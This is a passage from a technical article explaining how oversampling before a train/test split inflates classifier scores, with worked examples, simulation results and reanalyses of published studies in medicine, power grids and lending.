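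1. Copy randomly drawn failures until there are 950 failure rows. The dataset grows from 1,000 rows to 1,900.
2. Divide the 1,900 rows into five folds of 380, each with 190 failure rows and 190 safe runs.
3. Train on four folds and test on the fifth, until each fold has been the test set once.

In the right order, the engineer splits first:

1. Divide the 1,000 runs into five folds of 200, each with 10 failures and 190 safe runs.
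2. Set one fold aside. In the other four, copy the 40 failures until they fill 760 rows, as many as there are safe runs.
3. Train on those 1,520 rows and test on the 200 untouched runs.
4. Go back to the original rows and repeat the second and third steps for each of the other folds.

Some software enforces the right order. In tidymodels, a set of packages for the statistics language R, the resampling steps skip new data by default, so the test set keeps its natural mix of classes. Its documentation, *common pitfalls*, still warns users not to resample the whole dataset before splitting it.

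Both orders train each classifier on 1,520 rows, half of them failures, so the mistake doesn't show in the size or balance of the training data. When the data are oversampled before they are split, each failure fills 19 rows on average, and the shuffle scatters those rows over the five folds. A failure row in the test fold therefore almost always has an exact copy, or twin, in the training data.

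Blagus and Lusa (2015), in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, give a formula for how often this happens. Applied to an oversampled dataset of N rows, with m rows in the test fold and r rows for each failure, it is

P(twin) = 1 − C(N − r, m − r) / C(N − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all the other rows of the same failure landed in the same test fold. With N = 1,900, m = 380 and r = 19, it is about 2 in 10 trillion. The formula assumes that every failure has the same number of copies. Random draws leave some failures with only a few, which raises the average chance of having no twin to roughly one in eight million.

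Copying fewer failure rows does not help much. If the engineer stops when failures make up a fifth of the data, about 98% of the held-out failure rows still have an identical copy in the training data. Using more folds makes this overlap more likely, because a smaller test fold leaves more of the copies in training.

### A classifier with nothing to learn

Suppose the inputs in the running example are random numbers unrelated to whether a run fails. No classifier can then do better than chance on new runs. The engineer uses a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each run the label of the closest training row.

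When data are oversampled before they are split, a held-out failure row has a copy at distance zero in the training set, also labelled "failure". The classifier therefore achieves 100% recall on failures.

A held-out safe run has no copy in the training folds, because the engineer copied only failures. Those folds hold 810 distinct points: 760 other safe runs and all 50 failures, each present at least once. Since the inputs are noise, each point is equally likely to be the closest to the held-out run. The closest is a failure with probability 50/810, or 6.2%, so the classifier gets 93.8% of the safe runs right. Half of the test rows are failures, and it gets all of those right, so overall accuracy is (100% + 93.8%)/2, or 96.9%.

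When the data are split before they are oversampled, the training folds hold 760 safe runs and 40 failures, at 800 distinct points. Oversampling adds 720 copies of the failures, but these lie on existing points and don't change which point is closest to a held-out run. That closest point has a 40/800, or 5%, chance of being a failure, whether or not the held-out run failed. Recall is therefore 5%, accuracy on safe runs is 95%, and balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

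The copies let the classifier memorize individual cases. Also, because only failures have copies, any test row that exactly matches a training row must be a failure.

### Twins and a rebalanced test set

The wrong order also changes which cases the engineer scores. Half of the test rows are now failures instead of 5%, and 900 of the 950 failure rows are copies. Scoring both classifiers on both mixes separates this effect from that of the twins:

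| Score | Twins, 50% failures (wrong order) | Twins, 5% failures | No twins, 50% failures | No twins, 5% failures (right order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy on safe runs | 93.8% | 93.8% | 95% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 96.9% | 96.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 96.9% | 94.1% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Precision | 94.2% | 46.0% | 50% | 5% |
| F1 | 97.0% | 63.0% | 9.1% | 5% |

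Recall and balanced accuracy do not depend on the proportion of failures in the test set, so they are inflated only by copies of the same run appearing in both the training and test sets. Precision and F1 are inflated by both these copies and the higher proportion of failures. Accuracy can rise or fall when the proportion changes. Without the shared copies, it falls from 90.5% to 50% on the balanced set, because the classifier can no longer score well by calling most runs safe.

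Rebalancing also inflates the measured performance of a classifier that works. In the running example, the original classifier's F1 would rise from 43% to 84% on a balanced test set, even if no test record had a copy in the training set.

Blagus and Lusa measured both effects with a more realistic classifier. They generated 1,000 cases with ten inputs of pure noise, assigned 10% of the cases to the rare class, and trained classification trees with two-fold cross-validation. They repeated this 1,000 times for each method and order. The SMOTE results below are for the version that created five new cases for each rare case.

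| Method | Order | Accuracy on rare class | Accuracy on common class | F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random undersampling | wrong | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random undersampling | right | 50% | 50% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Random oversampling | wrong | 84% | 68% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Random oversampling | right | 23% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| SMOTE | wrong | 77% | 62% | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SMOTE | right | 38% | 62% | 0.16 | 0.50 |

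Undersampling before the split rebalances the test set without creating duplicates. F1 triples and ROC-AUC stays at 0.50. Random oversampling before the split also rebalances the test set, but it puts copies of the same records in both the training and test sets. If its trees had kept the error rates they showed when the data were split first, their F1 on a balanced test set would have been about 0.31. The duplicates account for the rest of the rise to 0.78 and for all of the rise in ROC-AUC.

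### Why the error makes oversampling look better than undersampling

All three methods are equally useless in these simulations when the data are split before resampling. Resampling first would give a ROC-AUC of 0.80 for random oversampling and 0.50 for undersampling, because that order favours whichever method puts more copies of the test cases into training.

Blagus and Lusa found the same pattern in 16 real datasets, ten from a public repository and six on gene expression in breast cancer. They ran 5-fold cross-validation 500 times on each. Random oversampling or SMOTE before splitting inflated the ROC-AUC, most of all on small datasets, whereas undersampling before splitting made no difference to it. On a lung dataset with 32 cases, the inflation was 0.14 for random oversampling and 0.23 for SMOTE. When they predicted relapse in 286 cancer patients from gene expression, the ROC-AUC was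 0.91 when they applied SMOTE before splitting and 0.54 when they applied it after. The inflation was marginal on two datasets with more than 4,000 cases, and on a task so easy that there was little room to improve.

Oversampling before splitting can also lead people to choose the wrong method. In a hepatitis dataset with 155 patients, 32 of whom died, oversampling ranked as the best way to handle the imbalance when it was done before the split. It ranked last when the data were split first, and undersampling did much better.

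Random oversampling caused more inflation than SMOTE on the noise data but less on the lung data, probably because of the number of rows derived from each rare case. To balance the classes, random oversampling gave each rare case about nine rows in the noise data but fewer than three in the lung data, which had 9 rare cases and 23 common ones. SMOTE gave each rare case six rows in both. SMOTE also inflated ROC-AUC more in the noise simulations when it created more rows, from 0.59 with one new row per rare case to 0.71 with five.

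Random undersampling creates no copies that could end up in both the training and test data, but more elaborate kinds of undersampling may still leak information. Blagus and Lusa describe a method that groups the common class into clusters and samples from each cluster separately. Its inventors reported accuracy 22 percentage points higher than with random undersampling, but they had cross-validated after resampling. Blagus and Lusa consider the result invalid because the common cases left in each dataset resemble one another, which makes them easier to classify. Another variant replaces each cluster with its average. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete point out in *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) that averages computed before the split can carry information about test cases into the training data.

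### Over-optimism is different from overfitting

Santos, Soares and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Validation for Imbalanced Datasets*, distinguish overfitting from over-optimism, the inflated score that results from oversampling before splitting. People sometimes call both overfitting. A model overfits when it follows its training data so closely that it does worse on new cases, and the usual symptom is a gap between its training and test scores. Over-optimism is a fault in the test rather than the model. When copies of the same case are in both the training and test data, the test score is close to the training score even if the model would fail on new cases.

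The one-nearest-neighbour classifier in the noise example classifies all its training rows correctly, so it overfits completely whether the data are split before or after oversampling. If the data are split first, the overfitting is visible as a gap between 100% accuracy in training and 50% balanced accuracy in testing, but this gap almost disappears if they are oversampled first.

Santos and colleagues measured that gap on 86 datasets with 15 oversampling algorithms and 5-fold cross-validation, oversampling both before and after the split. The table gives the average difference between training and test ROC-AUC for some of the algorithms. Cluster-based copying groups each class into clusters, then copies cases to even out the cluster sizes.

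| Method | Gap in the wrong order | Gap in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| No oversampling | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| SMOTE | 0.023 | 0.087 |
| Random oversampling | 0.018 | 0.097 |
| Cluster-based copying | 0.011 | 0.112 |

The training scores were similar in both orders, so the smaller gaps must come mostly from higher test scores. This suggests that random oversampling before the split inflated test scores by about 0.08 on average.

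The two methods that make exact copies have the largest gaps between training and test scores when the data are split first, and the smallest when the data are oversampled first. Oversampling first would therefore reassure an engineer who checks for overfitting by comparing these scores, because the gap is smaller than with no oversampling. Splitting first removes the over-optimism but not the overfitting. Santos and colleagues treat a gap of around 0.1 as a sign of overfitting, and random oversampling comes close to that even when the data are split first.

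### Some learners gain more from twins than others

The classifier in the noise example memorized every training row, but other classifiers memorize less. One can measure how much this difference matters by adding copies of some test rows to the training data and leaving the test set unchanged, which produces twins without any rebalancing.

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) did this with 20% of the test rows, on eight datasets with five random splits each. ROC-AUC rose by 1.5 percentage points on average. Random forests gained 2.6 points and logistic regression 0.7. On several easy datasets, the clean ROC-AUC was already above 0.98, which left little room for inflation. On the two hardest datasets, the average gains were 3.6 and 4.8 points.

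Roth ran a similar test on many more datasets, between 989 and 2,047 for each learner. The table gives the effect size d_z, the mean rise in ROC-AUC divided by the standard deviation of the rise across datasets. A high d_z means the score rises consistently, but not necessarily by much.

| Learner | 5% duplicated | 10% duplicated | 30% duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
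| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

Roth attributes the ranking to how well each learner can memorise single cases. An unrestricted decision tree can put every training row in its own leaf, and a nearest-neighbour classifier stores the rows themselves. XGBoost is powerful, but its default settings limit tree depth and penalise extreme predictions. Logistic regression has one coefficient per input, so a few extra copies of a case can hardly change what it predicts for that case alone.

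The rises were small. In a summary of the work, *Which leakage types actually matter?* (2026), Roth gives an average of 0.024 for decision trees and 0.004 for naive Bayes when 10% of the rows were duplicated. Oversampling before the split leaks much more, because almost every held-out failure then has a twin, and usually many, while no safe run has any. In Sharma's experiment, four test rows in five had no twin, and the rest had only one. A 5-nearest-neighbours classifier would give that one twin one vote in five, whereas in the oversampled running example the twins would normally have all five votes.

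### Does the inflation disappear in larger datasets?

Roth also tested oversampling itself. On 777 imbalanced datasets, random oversampling and SMOTE inflated ROC-AUC about equally, with a d_z of 0.56 and 0.55. In a separate experiment on 206 datasets, Roth drew subsets of different sizes, kept the class ratio the same, and measured the average inflation from oversampling:

| Rows | Average rise in ROC-AUC |
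|---|---|
| 50 | 0.247 |
| 100 | 0.212 |
| 200 | 0.177 |
| 500 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.079 |
| 2,000 | 0.069 |

Roth's paper is inconsistent about when the data were oversampled in these experiments. Roth describes the oversampling on the 777 datasets as coming before the split, and the summary labels it "SMOTE before split". But Roth also states that in all the experiments, each row was scored only by models that had never seen it, which is impossible if copies cross the split. The size of the inflation supports the first description. Oversampling only the training data barely changes ROC-AUC, as Andersen and colleagues found on clinical data, so it could hardly raise the score by 0.07 to 0.25.

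Roth suggests that inflation falls as the dataset grows because a model trained on more data already generalises well, so the copied rows add little. This explanation requires real signal in the data. In the noise example, size makes no difference. With 10,000 runs and 500 failures, the chance that the closest point to a safe run is a failure is still 6.2% (500/8,100), and recall is still 100%.

Oversampling before splitting can substantially inflate estimates even on large datasets. Roth reports average inflation of 0.129 at 5,000 rows and 0.122 at 10,000, but excludes these figures from the trend because they come from a different pool, in which only 59 datasets were imbalanced enough. The jump from 0.069 to 0.129 is probably due to the change of datasets.

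### Why scaling before the split matters less

People also often rescale the inputs before splitting the data, for example by subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This leaks information too, since the test rows affect the mean. But each row changes the mean only slightly, and rescaling doesn't use the labels.

Sharma found that scaling before the split lowered ROC-AUC by 0.01 percentage points on average, and filling in missing values before the split lowered it by 0.11. Neither change was statistically significant. Roth tested nine variants of preparing data before the split and found little or no inflation from any of them. *Uncovering Data Leakage in Imbalanced Datasets with Popular Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), a thesis from Charles University in Prague, compares several kinds of leakage on more than 30 imbalanced datasets. It reports that leakage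 from oversampling can severely distort performance, while the other kinds have marginal or negligible effects on average, with some exceptions.

Steps that use the labels are riskier. In Sharma's experiments, choosing the most predictive inputs before the split raised ROC-AUC by 1.9 points, slightly more than the duplicated rows did.

### SMOTE and class weights in the same order

SMOTE creates each new row between two real ones instead of making exact copies. If it runs before the split, one of those real rows can land in the test set while the new row stays in training. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) describes the resulting scores as measuring how well a model memorises rather than how it would do on unseen data. Apicella and colleagues call this synthesis leakage. They also warn that synthetic rows can end up in the test set, so part of the score comes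 from cases that never occurred.

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, tested whether the order alone causes the inflation. The data describe 7,043 customers of a fictional telecoms company, 26.5% of whom left. Roy trained ten types of classifier to predict who would leave, with either SMOTE or class weights, in both orders, and repeated everything with 15 random seeds. In the wrong order, Roy also scaled the inputs before splitting. The averages were:

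| Order | Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | SMOTE | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Wrong | Class weights | 76.7% | 57.2% |
| Right | SMOTE | 76.8% | 57.9% |
| Right | Class weights | 76.6% | 57.0% |

Roy's headline figure, that the wrong order inflates F1 by 13.1 points, is an average over runs with SMOTE and runs with class weights. The inflation is 26 points with SMOTE alone and close to zero with class weights. On two further datasets, class weights in the wrong order inflated F1 by only 0.05 points for telecoms customers and 0.02 points for bank customers.

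Roy attributes the inflation to the way SMOTE builds each new row between two existing ones, its parents. Roy found that 36.6% of the synthetic rows in the training data had at least one parent in the test set. This is about what chance would give, since each parent had a 20% chance of being there, and 1 − 0.8² is 36%.

The comparison with class weights does not isolate that mechanism, however, because applying SMOTE before the split both creates rows related to the test cases and rebalances the test set. Class weights add no rows, so they do neither. SMOTE raised the share of leavers in the test set from 26.5% to 50%, and about 64% of those leavers were synthetic.

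The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much the changed class mix and the related rows each add to F1. An accuracy of 76.8% and an F1 of 57.9% on the original mix imply a recall of about 60% and a false positive rate of about 17%. On a balanced test set, those rates would give an F1 of about 68%. So roughly 10 of the 26 F1 points come from the changed mix, and the other 16 come from training rows that are related to test rows.

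How much each of the two effects contributes depends on the classifier. Logistic regression had the smallest rise in F1, at 15 points, and the same calculation suggests that nearly all of it came from the changed mix. The neural network had the largest rise, at 30 points. These unequal rises moved logistic regression from first to last among the ten classifiers, with an F1 of 62.9% when SMOTE was applied after the split and 78.0% when it was applied before.

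## How far has oversampling before the split inflated published results?

Research on preterm birth (birth before 37 weeks of pregnancy) shows how large the inflation can be. A public database released in 2008 contains 300 recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus, each about 30 minutes long and from a different pregnancy. Of these pregnancies, 262 ended at term and 38 (12.7%) ended early. Classifiers have to predict from a recording whether the pregnancy will end early or at term.

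Doctors still find preterm birth hard to predict, yet many papers reported near-perfect results on this database. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues investigated why in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*. Among the 160 works that cited the database by January 2020, they found 24 that trained classifiers on it and gave clear results, and they considered only three of these evaluations sound. Eight papers tested on a subset of the recordings without justifying it. Two cut the recordings into segments, which can put pieces of one recording in both the training and the test data. The other eleven appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data.

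### Eleven preterm birth studies, repeated in both orders

Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt the methods of those eleven papers, programming more than fifty kinds of input feature. Where a paper left out a detail, they filled it in as favourably as they could. They then ran each method with stratified 10-fold cross-validation, once oversampling before the split and once after it. The table shows ROC-AUC for the seven papers that reported it. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that creates more new rows around the rare cases that are hardest to classify.

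| Classifier and oversampler | Published | Repeated, oversampled first | Repeated, split first | Repeated, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
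| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Random forest, ADASYN, early recordings | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

ROC-AUC averaged 0.96 with oversampling before the split and 0.55 with oversampling after it. The other four papers had reported accuracies of 83% to 97%. Their methods had ROC-AUCs between 0.47 and 0.57 when the data was split first.

Most of these corrected scores are indistinguishable from guessing. With 38 preterm cases, the ROC-AUC of a useless classifier has a standard error of about 0.05, and only two scores are above 0.60, which is two standard errors above chance. Trying 19 oversampling algorithms and tuning their settings raised the best score only to 0.65. The recordings may still weakly predict preterm birth. The best single feature, a measure of how irregular the signal is, had a ROC-AUC of 0.69, but it was the best of several thousand,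 and the highest score among so many will overstate the feature's true performance.

The three papers with sound evaluations reported modest results. One reached 89% accuracy on a subset where always predicting "term" would have scored 86%. Another identified 68% of the preterm cases and 71% of the term cases, and the third raised ROC-AUC from 0.57 to 0.60 by adding a new feature.

The evidence that the eleven papers oversampled before splitting is indirect. Vandewiele and colleagues inferred it from the published descriptions and from the fact that they could approach the published scores only by oversampling first. Still, it is hard to see what else would raise so many different methods from near chance to near perfection on the same 300 recordings. Vandewiele and colleagues also applied SMOTE to 10,000 points of random noise, 10% of them labelled positive. ROC-AUC was 0.95 when SMOTE came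 before the split and 0.48 when it came after.

Later papers sometimes misreport these findings. Intharah and colleagues write that the scores of more than 20 preterm birth studies collapsed. That is close to the number of papers with some suspected flaw (21), but almost twice the number that anyone reran. Another common figure, 3 to 10%, is the approximate gain in ROC-AUC from correct oversampling compared with no oversampling, not the size of the inflation. The inflation was about ten times as large in some cases.

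### Fifteen datasets of medical scans

The preterm birth papers all use the same small dataset, which has little signal, so one would expect the worst inflation there. Demircioğlu (2024) measured the inflation on 15 public radiomics datasets in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*. Radiomics turns medical scans into hundreds or thousands of numerical features and uses them to predict, for example, whether a tumour is malignant. The datasets each had between 51 and 922 patients, and usually more features than patients.

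Demircioğlu compared four oversampling methods, two undersampling methods and one that combines SMOTE with undersampling. Demircioğlu tested each method both ways, resampling before the split and resampling after it, in 5-fold cross-validation repeated 30 times. In every repeat, Demircioğlu picked the model with the highest ROC-AUC from each of the two approaches. The bias is the difference between the two chosen models' scores, averaged over the repeats.

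The largest bias on any dataset, with any method that created new rows, was 0.34 in ROC-AUC, 0.33 in sensitivity (recall of the positive class), 0.37 in specificity (accuracy on the negative class) and 0.31 in balanced accuracy. The last two figures come from the results section. The abstract swaps them, which must be wrong because balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so its bias could not reach 0.37 if theirs never exceeded 0.33 and 0.31.

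Undersampling before the split, which creates no twins, changed ROC-AUC by at most 0.04.

Oversampling before the split lowered (improved) the Brier score by up to 0.18, although oversampling normally makes it worse on new cases. Copies of the same case in both the training and test data probably account for only part of that improvement. If the test data have been oversampled too, the inflated probabilities match the inflated share of rare cases, so a calibration check on those data will wrongly suggest that the probabilities are fine.

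The bias grew with the imbalance, because a more imbalanced dataset needs more new rows. As a rule of thumb, Demircioğlu suggests that ROC-AUC rises by about 0.10 for each unit of the class ratio, the number of common cases for every rare one. In simulations on random labels, ROC-AUC reached 0.90, largely regardless of the size of the dataset. The rule can't be extended to the running example, which has a ratio of 19 to 1, because the most imbalanced of the 15 datasets had a ratio of only 4 to 1. Extending it in a straight line would give a bias of 1.8, but ROC-AUC can't exceed 1.

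Demircioğlu applied the rule to a paper by Hinzpeter and colleagues, who reported that a classifier could detect bone metastases that radiologists cannot see on CT scans. They reported a ROC-AUC of 0.85 but describe oversampling before the split, with a class ratio of about 2.3. Demircioğlu estimates that the true value is between 0.65 and 0.70. This estimate is extrapolated from other datasets rather than obtained by rerunning the study, so it is more a reason to doubt the published figure than a replacement for it.

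In a second example, the condition being predicted is about as rare as failures in simulated safety data. W. Liu and colleagues predicted lung metastases in 9,738 patients with thyroid cancer, of whom 212 (2.2%) had them. They too resampled before splitting, and reported a ROC-AUC of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. Demircioğlu treats the undersampled figure as roughly unbiased and the difference of 0.14 as inflation. Experiments that split first support this reading, because in them oversampling rarely changes ROC-AUC by anything close to 0.14. A ROC-AUC of 0.85 would still be useful, but it means that when the model compares a patient who has metastases with one who doesn't, it ranks them wrongly 15% of the time instead of 1%.

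### A simulated power grid

The same question arises for a 2022 study that predicts whether a simulated decentralised power grid is stable. Consumers in such a grid adjust their demand to a price that depends on the grid's frequency. The simulation has one producer and three consumers, connected in a star. Its twelve inputs are each participant's reaction time, power produced or consumed, and price sensitivity. The public dataset contains 10,000 simulated cases, 6,380 unstable and 3,620 stable. Because failures are the majority, oversampling copies the stable cases.

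The researchers trained several classifiers on 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%. XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, had an accuracy of 94.7% on the original data and 96.8% with random oversampling. The best result with undersampling was 94.5%, from a neural network. They concluded that oversampling works better than undersampling or using the original data.

Their description lists the steps in the order of normalising the data, resampling, modelling and evaluating. It refers to classifiers applied to oversampled datasets, and it doesn't say that they resampled only the training part. That leaves the order open. One can calculate what the wrong order would have produced:

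1. Balancing the classes takes 6,380 − 3,620 = 2,760 copies of stable cases, or 0.76 per case on average. The dataset grows to 12,760 rows, half of them stable.
2. A random 30% of the rows go into the test set. Take a stable row from it. The chance that no randomly added copy of the same case (other than the row itself) is in the training data is about e^(−0.7 × 0.76), or 0.59.
3. If the test row is an original, which is true of 57% of stable rows, nothing else can be its twin. If it is a copy (43%), its original must also have landed in the test set, which has a chance of 0.3.
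4. The chance of having no twin is therefore 0.59 × (0.57 + 0.43 × 0.3), or 41%. The other 59% of stable test rows have a twin in the training data.

Stable rows make up half of the test set, so about 30% of all test rows would have a twin. If XGBoost classified all of those correctly and kept its error rate of 5.3% on the rest, its accuracy would be

0.296 + 0.704 × 0.947 = 96.3%

The researchers also gave results for two other classifiers on the original data and with random oversampling, which allows the same calculation:

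| Classifier | Original data | Expected from twins | Published, with random oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 94.7% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| LightGBM (another form of gradient boosting) | 94.6% | 96.2% | 95.7% |
| Neural network | 93.4% | 95.4% | 95.7% |

All three published figures are within about half a percentage point of what would result if test records had exact copies in the training data. That is consistent with oversampling before the split, but doesn't prove it.

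Even without twins, a rebalanced test set could have changed the accuracy, by an amount that depends on which class the errors were in. The same XGBoost classifier would score 95.8% on a balanced test set if all its errors on the original data were unstable cases, and 92.7% if they were all stable cases. Rebalancing alone therefore falls short of the published 96.8%, but that figure is within the possible range of 95.8% to 97.0% for rebalancing and twins together. For LightGBM, rebalancing alone could be enough to reach the published accuracy.

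The neural network's results suggest that something besides twins also affected its accuracy. Its accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.5% with random undersampling, even though undersampling creates no twins and leaves less data to train on. If the researchers undersampled before the split, the test set changed as well, which could explain the rise. The rise could also be due to chance, since the study used a single split and an accuracy near 94% on 3,000 test cases has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

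Oversampling may also have made XGBoost better. The researchers tuned its settings, and settings that suit the oversampled data could account for part of the gain. But the original classes were split only 64 to 36, so there was little imbalance to correct, and class weights or oversampling seldom help a strong learner much even when imbalance is severe. Splitting the 10,000 public cases first and rerunning XGBoost would settle the question.

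Whether oversampling came before or after the split, the extra 2.1 points of accuracy are weak evidence about safety. Random oversampling here copies only stable cases, so duplicates shared between the training and test sets would make the classifier seem better at recognising safe conditions, with fewer false alarms. A grid operator would want to know how many unstable cases the classifier misses, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

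### How common is the mistake?

Intharah and colleagues have the best available estimate of how often researchers oversample before splitting, because they drew papers at random. They searched three databases and found 22,426 records on oversampling. They classified 14,738 of these as applications, meaning papers that use an existing resampling method on a particular problem. They drew 300 of the applications, 100 from each of three periods, and tried to get the full text of 50 per period. They obtained 116 of the 150 papers and confirmed that 110 were applications.

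| Period | Applications found by the search | Read in full | Resampled before the split | Resampled only the training data | Order unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2020 | 1,198 | 29 | 11 (38%) | 10 | 8 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 2,543 | 42 | 22 (52%) | 10 | 10 |
| Since 2024 | 10,997 | 39 | 13 (33%) | 21 | 5 |
| All | 14,738 | 110 | 46 (42%) | 41 | 23 |

Of 110 papers, 46 (42%) oversampled before splitting the data, but this share does not weight the periods by their size, and three quarters of all applications date from 2024 or later. Weighting by the size of each period gives an estimate of 37.0%, with a 95% interval from 25.6% to 48.4%. This estimate assumes that papers with an unclear order of steps split the data first. If all of them had oversampled first, the weighted share would be about 53%.

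Papers now more often state that they resampled only the training data (21 of 39 since 2024, compared with 20 of 71 before). The share that resampled before splitting rose and then fell, so it shows no clear trend, and with about 40 papers per period, a difference of this size could be chance.

In 46 of the 110 papers, the researchers scored their models on resampled test data. This count is separate from the earlier 46, and the two groups may not be the same papers. Researchers can split the data correctly and then balance the test set on its own. No duplicates are then shared between the training and test sets, but the balancing still inflates precision and F1.

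AI systems coded the papers using written rules. Separate sessions coded every paper a second time without seeing the first codes, and the two sets of codes agreed on 96.4% of the items about safeguards such as the order of resampling. Another session settled the disagreements. The human authors then checked 86 of the settled codes, including every change that could alter a count, and found no errors. Agreement between two sessions of the same AI model is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people, because both sessions may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The human check partly reduces that risk.

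The sample has other limits. The 34 papers that Intharah and colleagues could not obtain may differ from the rest. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for terms such as "SMOTE" and "imbalanced", so they would have missed papers that oversample without mentioning it there. Of the 289 applications in the full sample, two thirds used plain SMOTE and 37% were in medicine, the largest field. Nobody has done a comparable count for simulated safety data. Intharah and colleagues also did not measure how much the mistake changed the scores of the papers that made it.

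Demircioğlu found a lower share in a smaller check of 34 radiomics papers from 2023 that mentioned imbalance or resampling. In five of them (15%), the description strongly suggested resampling before the split, and in one it was too vague to tell. With so few papers, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 30%, which overlaps the larger audit's interval. Demircioğlu concludes that the mistake is not widespread, but 15% is a high share for an error that can raise ROC-AUC by 0.3.

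The mistake seems much rarer among specialists, or at least harder to detect. Of the 71 experimental studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, only one reported numbers that imply the whole dataset was oversampled before cross-validation, but about half didn't make clear which step came first.

Testing on data from another source would expose the inflation, because those data contain no copies of training cases. Only 6 of the 110 applications ran such a test. Demircioğlu suspects that researchers whose model does badly on outside data tend to blame overfitting or unreliable features, so the real cause could go unnoticed even then.

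Intharah and colleagues also searched the medical database PubMed for studies that compare resampling before the split with resampling only the training data. All eight studies they found reported that resampling before the split inflated results. People are more likely to write about leakage when they have found some, so these studies are good evidence that the problem occurs in many fields, but not that it occurs every time.

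### The wider count of papers with leakage

Oversampling before the split is one of many ways to leak information from the test data. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews in which researchers had looked for leakage in their own fields, and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their 2022 preprint had given 329. By May 2024, a running list on Princeton University's website had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

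These totals can't be turned into a rate. The preprint describes its count as a lower bound, not as a sample of the literature. The count depends on which fields have been reviewed, and a single review of papers that predict court decisions supplies 156 of the 648. Most of the reviews checked the papers' text but not their code, so they would have missed errors that appear only in the code.

The totals also don't show how many papers oversampled before the split, because the list has no category for it. Ten of its 41 reviews mention preparing the training and test data together, which includes oversampling but also scaling and filling in missing values. Those ten cover 154 papers, many of which had other errors. The list also includes the preterm birth papers (21 of 24) under other headings.

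Kapoor and Narayanan also reran four political science papers that compare complex models with logistic regression for predicting civil war. One filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one used inputs that partly revealed the outcome. After correction, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression. Filling in missing values before the split made almost no difference on average in Sharma's experiments, so an error that is usually harmless can overturn a paper's main finding.

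Such an error doesn't make a paper's claim false, as explained on the Princeton University page, but it leaves the claim without enough evidence. In the power grid study, for instance, XGBoost achieved 94.7% on the original data, which had no copied rows, so the validity of that result doesn't depend on whether the 96.8% is valid.

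## Does choosing a model by cross-validation distort its reported score?

Setting aside a test set before oversampling protects the final score. But engineers usually choose the learner, tree depth and decision threshold earlier, using validation scores from a second split of the remaining data. Oversampling before that split puts copies of the same example on both sides and inflates the validation scores. Even without leakage, the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

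### Misleading validation, honest test

*The Right Way to Oversample in Predictive Modeling*, an online tutorial, uses about 122,600 loans from the lender Lending Club, 19% of which went bad. The tutorial sets aside 10% of the loans for testing. It then applies SMOTE to the rest until good and bad loans are equally common, splits off 10% of the result for validation, and trains a random forest of 25 trees. For comparison, it repeats the process but splits off the validation loans before applying SMOTE.

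| Order | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Validation recall | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE, then validation split | 88.5% | 80.2% | 81.2% | 13.0% |
| Validation split, then SMOTE | 80.0% | 80.3% | 13.8% | 14.3% |

The two forests performed about equally poorly on the test set. Of the 2,301 bad loans, one found 299 and the other 328, and both forests were less accurate than a rule that calls every loan good, which is 81.2% accurate. Only the validation scores in the second row indicated this poor performance.

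Most of the false 81% validation recall probably comes from synthetic rows. After SMOTE, 77% of the bad-loan rows are synthetic. The forest could identify many of them by the fractional values SMOTE creates in yes-or-no columns, such as the one for each loan grade. If the forest correctly classified every synthetic row and 14% of the real bad loans, its validation recall would be 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.14, or 80%.

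The same mistake can change which model is selected. *How to do cross-validation when upsampling data*, another tutorial, uses 5-fold cross-validation to compare 12 random forests on thyroid data in which about 6% of patients are ill. The forests have 50, 100 or 200 trees and a maximum depth of 4, 6, 10 or 12, and the tutorial selects the one with the highest recall.

| Method | Winning forest | Cross-validated recall | Test recall |
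|---|---|---|---|
| No oversampling | not given | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| SMOTE before making the folds | 200 trees, depth 12 | 98.4% | 91.1% |
| SMOTE inside each training fold | 50 trees, depth 4 | 84.9% | 83.9% |

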